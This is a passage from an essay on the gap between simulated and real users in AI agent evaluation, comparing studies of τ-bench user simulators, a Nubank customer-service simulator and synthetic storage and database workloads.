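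So histories that a model could easily recognise as artificial ranked the models in nearly the same order as real conversations did. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency that extends to serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following. Newer models also tend to score better on both, which by itself would produce some agreement. The result suggests that a rough overall ranking can hold even when the synthetic histories differ greatly from real ones, but it doesn't help a tester who needs a failure rate.

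### Simulated customers change the success rate

Replay keeps the user's side of the conversation real. Two studies of τ-bench instead kept the agent and the tasks fixed and changed who played the user. In τ-bench, a customer asks an agent to change a flight or return a purchase, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give all the details at the start, write in full sentences and stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words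 or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one example, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier and GPT-4o took three.

The study measured features as well as outcomes, so it shows how well one predicts the other. For behaviour, it scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people's communication style, sharing of information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For outcomes, it sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks. The table gives the average of the four behaviour scores for some of the simulators:

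| Who played the user | Match in behaviour (0–100) | Gap in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 91.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 |
| HumanLike-7B | 52.1 | 22.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 34.7 | 19.2 |

The first row compares separate groups of people, so its gap serves as a noise floor. GPT-4o's gap is close to that floor, although its writing style was among the least human of the simulators. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a person overall, but its gap was almost twice as large as GPT-4o's. The two simulators with the lowest behaviour scores in the table also had the largest gaps. The features can therefore expose a very poor simulator, but they are a bad guide to which of two passable ones will give the right success rate.

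Zhou and colleagues then tried to improve a simulator by correcting the features where it differed from people. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, and the share of words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the gap in success grew from 18 to 29 points. Fifty tasks are too few to be conclusive, but a tester who tracked only politeness and the timing of information would have called the new simulator an improvement.

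In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. A change of simulator can therefore be mistaken for a large improvement in the agent.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of success with a simulated customer, from never to always, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The overall difference is only about 5 points because larger differences at individual levels partly cancel out. The gap at each level averaged 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks the simulated customer had never completed, but only 39.0% on tasks it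 had completed in three of five attempts.

Some of this gap would have appeared even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to represent the simulator's success rate. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, and would then count as one the simulator never completes. Fresh runs for the comparison would have removed this effect, but the effect can't explain the difference between groups of people, who all did tasks from the same set. The gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often (39.4% against 50.6%). A synthetic set that matches the average user may therefore predict behaviour well for some users and poorly for others.

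Simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns, actions and words per turn, so they would have passed a simple length check. But the conversations failed for different reasons. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent was responsible for 48.9% with simulated customers and 24.5% with people. People caused most of their own failures, for instance by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might overlook how badly it coped with confused customers.

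In both studies, the participants had no history with the agent and were paid to act out someone else's problem in one short conversation. Real customers with their own money at stake may differ from them as well.

### Four diagnostics and two live tests

A customer-service study from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank comes closer to real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with those of real customers asking about the delivery of a bank card. The team had 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of the agent. The main simulator was Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, where two of the researchers work. The team also built a simpler simulator from two prompts for comparison.

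They ran four diagnostics:

- **Length** matched badly. The median customer wrote 19 words in total and the median simulated customer 111. A limit of eight turns also cut off a quarter of the simulated conversations, or at least left them with exactly eight.
- **Embeddings** put the average simulated conversation closer to the average real one than to conversations on other subjects. But this was true of both simulators, and Snowglobe was clearly closer than the simple one for only two of the four versions.
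- **Failure scores** came from a model that checked each conversation for five faults, such as failing to verify what the customer had entered. Snowglobe's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones across the four versions, and the simple simulator's had a correlation of −0.09.
- **Human judgment** came from seven experts who labelled 100 conversations as real or simulated. They were right about 77, which puts the distance between the two sets at 0.54 or more, apart from sampling error.

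Snowglobe failed the length check and the experts' test, but it correctly identified the best and worst versions. The embeddings barely distinguished it from a simulator that ranked the best version last. Of the four diagnostics, only the failure scores measured the agent's behaviour, and only they showed which simulator was useful for choosing a version. But four versions is a small sample. Snowglobe put five of the six possible pairs in the right order, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six.

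The simulations then helped to choose two changes that did well with real customers. The team simulated five versions of a successor that handled more kinds of card request, and picked the one that made the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff (16.0%, down from 22.4% for the initial version). In a live test against the old card-delivery agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a satisfaction score that runs from −100 to 100 rose by 36.7 points. Later the team screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and replaced the underlying model. The share of customers served without a person rose by another 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

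These results support using simulation to find promising candidates, but they don't show that it predicted the live results. The first live test compared the new agent with its predecessor, while the simulations had compared versions of the new agent with each other. For the second live test, the simulation results were mixed. The chosen model left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing one (22.6% against 37.6%) but failed far more often to look up the status of a request (35.2% against 2.4%), and the team revised the model's instructions before going live. The rejected candidates never reached customers, so nobody knows how many of them were good. Alcobaça and colleagues say that screening doesn't require simulations to replicate production figures exactly.

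The simulator also generated the tools' responses without keeping a database, so the agent's effects on lasting records went untested. Those records are a large part of any long-run state.

### Lessons from storage and databases

Engineers who build storage systems and databases have faced this problem for decades. They have the advantage that performance is easy to measure, since they can run a synthetic workload and a recorded one on the same machine and compare the speeds. Gregory Ganger warned in 1995 that obvious simplifying assumptions make synthetic disk requests unrepresentative. Kurmas and Keeton write in *Practical applications of Iterative Workload Distillation* that a synthetic workload is accurate only if it shares certain key properties with the real one, and that nobody knows in advance which properties those are.

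*Redbench* (Wehrstein, Stemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of matching a synthetic workload to a real one on the wrong property. Many databases save a query's result and return it when the same query arrives again, unless the data has changed. The researchers built a simple workload from standard benchmark queries, with about the same share of repeated queries as a real log from Amazon's Redshift service (74% against 73%). But in the simple workload, the data always changed between a query and its repeat, so no saved result could be reused. In the real log, 72% of queries repeated an earlier one with no such change in between.

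On four commercial databases, saving results made the simple workload run at most 1.08 times as fast. With saved results, a workload that kept the order and timing of the real log ran 1.10 to 2.00 times as fast, and another version, which repeated itself too much, ran 2.12 to 2.98 times as fast. The text of the real queries is not public, so the true speed-up is unknown, but the simple workload would have misled anyone deciding whether to build the feature by making it look almost worthless.

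*2DIO* (Wang, Khor and Desnoyers, 2026) found the same effect in storage traces. Synthetic traces can match how often a program reads each block of data and still miss the sudden jumps in performance that occur as a cache grows. The traces reproduced those jumps only when they matched the distance between one use of a block and the next. Similarly, the density of corrections in a coding history doesn't show whether the corrections are clustered.

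Even recorded agent sessions can mislead if they come from the wrong system. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports tests of the computers that run large models. When tested with sessions recorded from the model the operators meant to run, the system reached only about 60% of the throughput that public recordings had suggested. These sessions also showed that work was unevenly distributed between machines before the system went into production.
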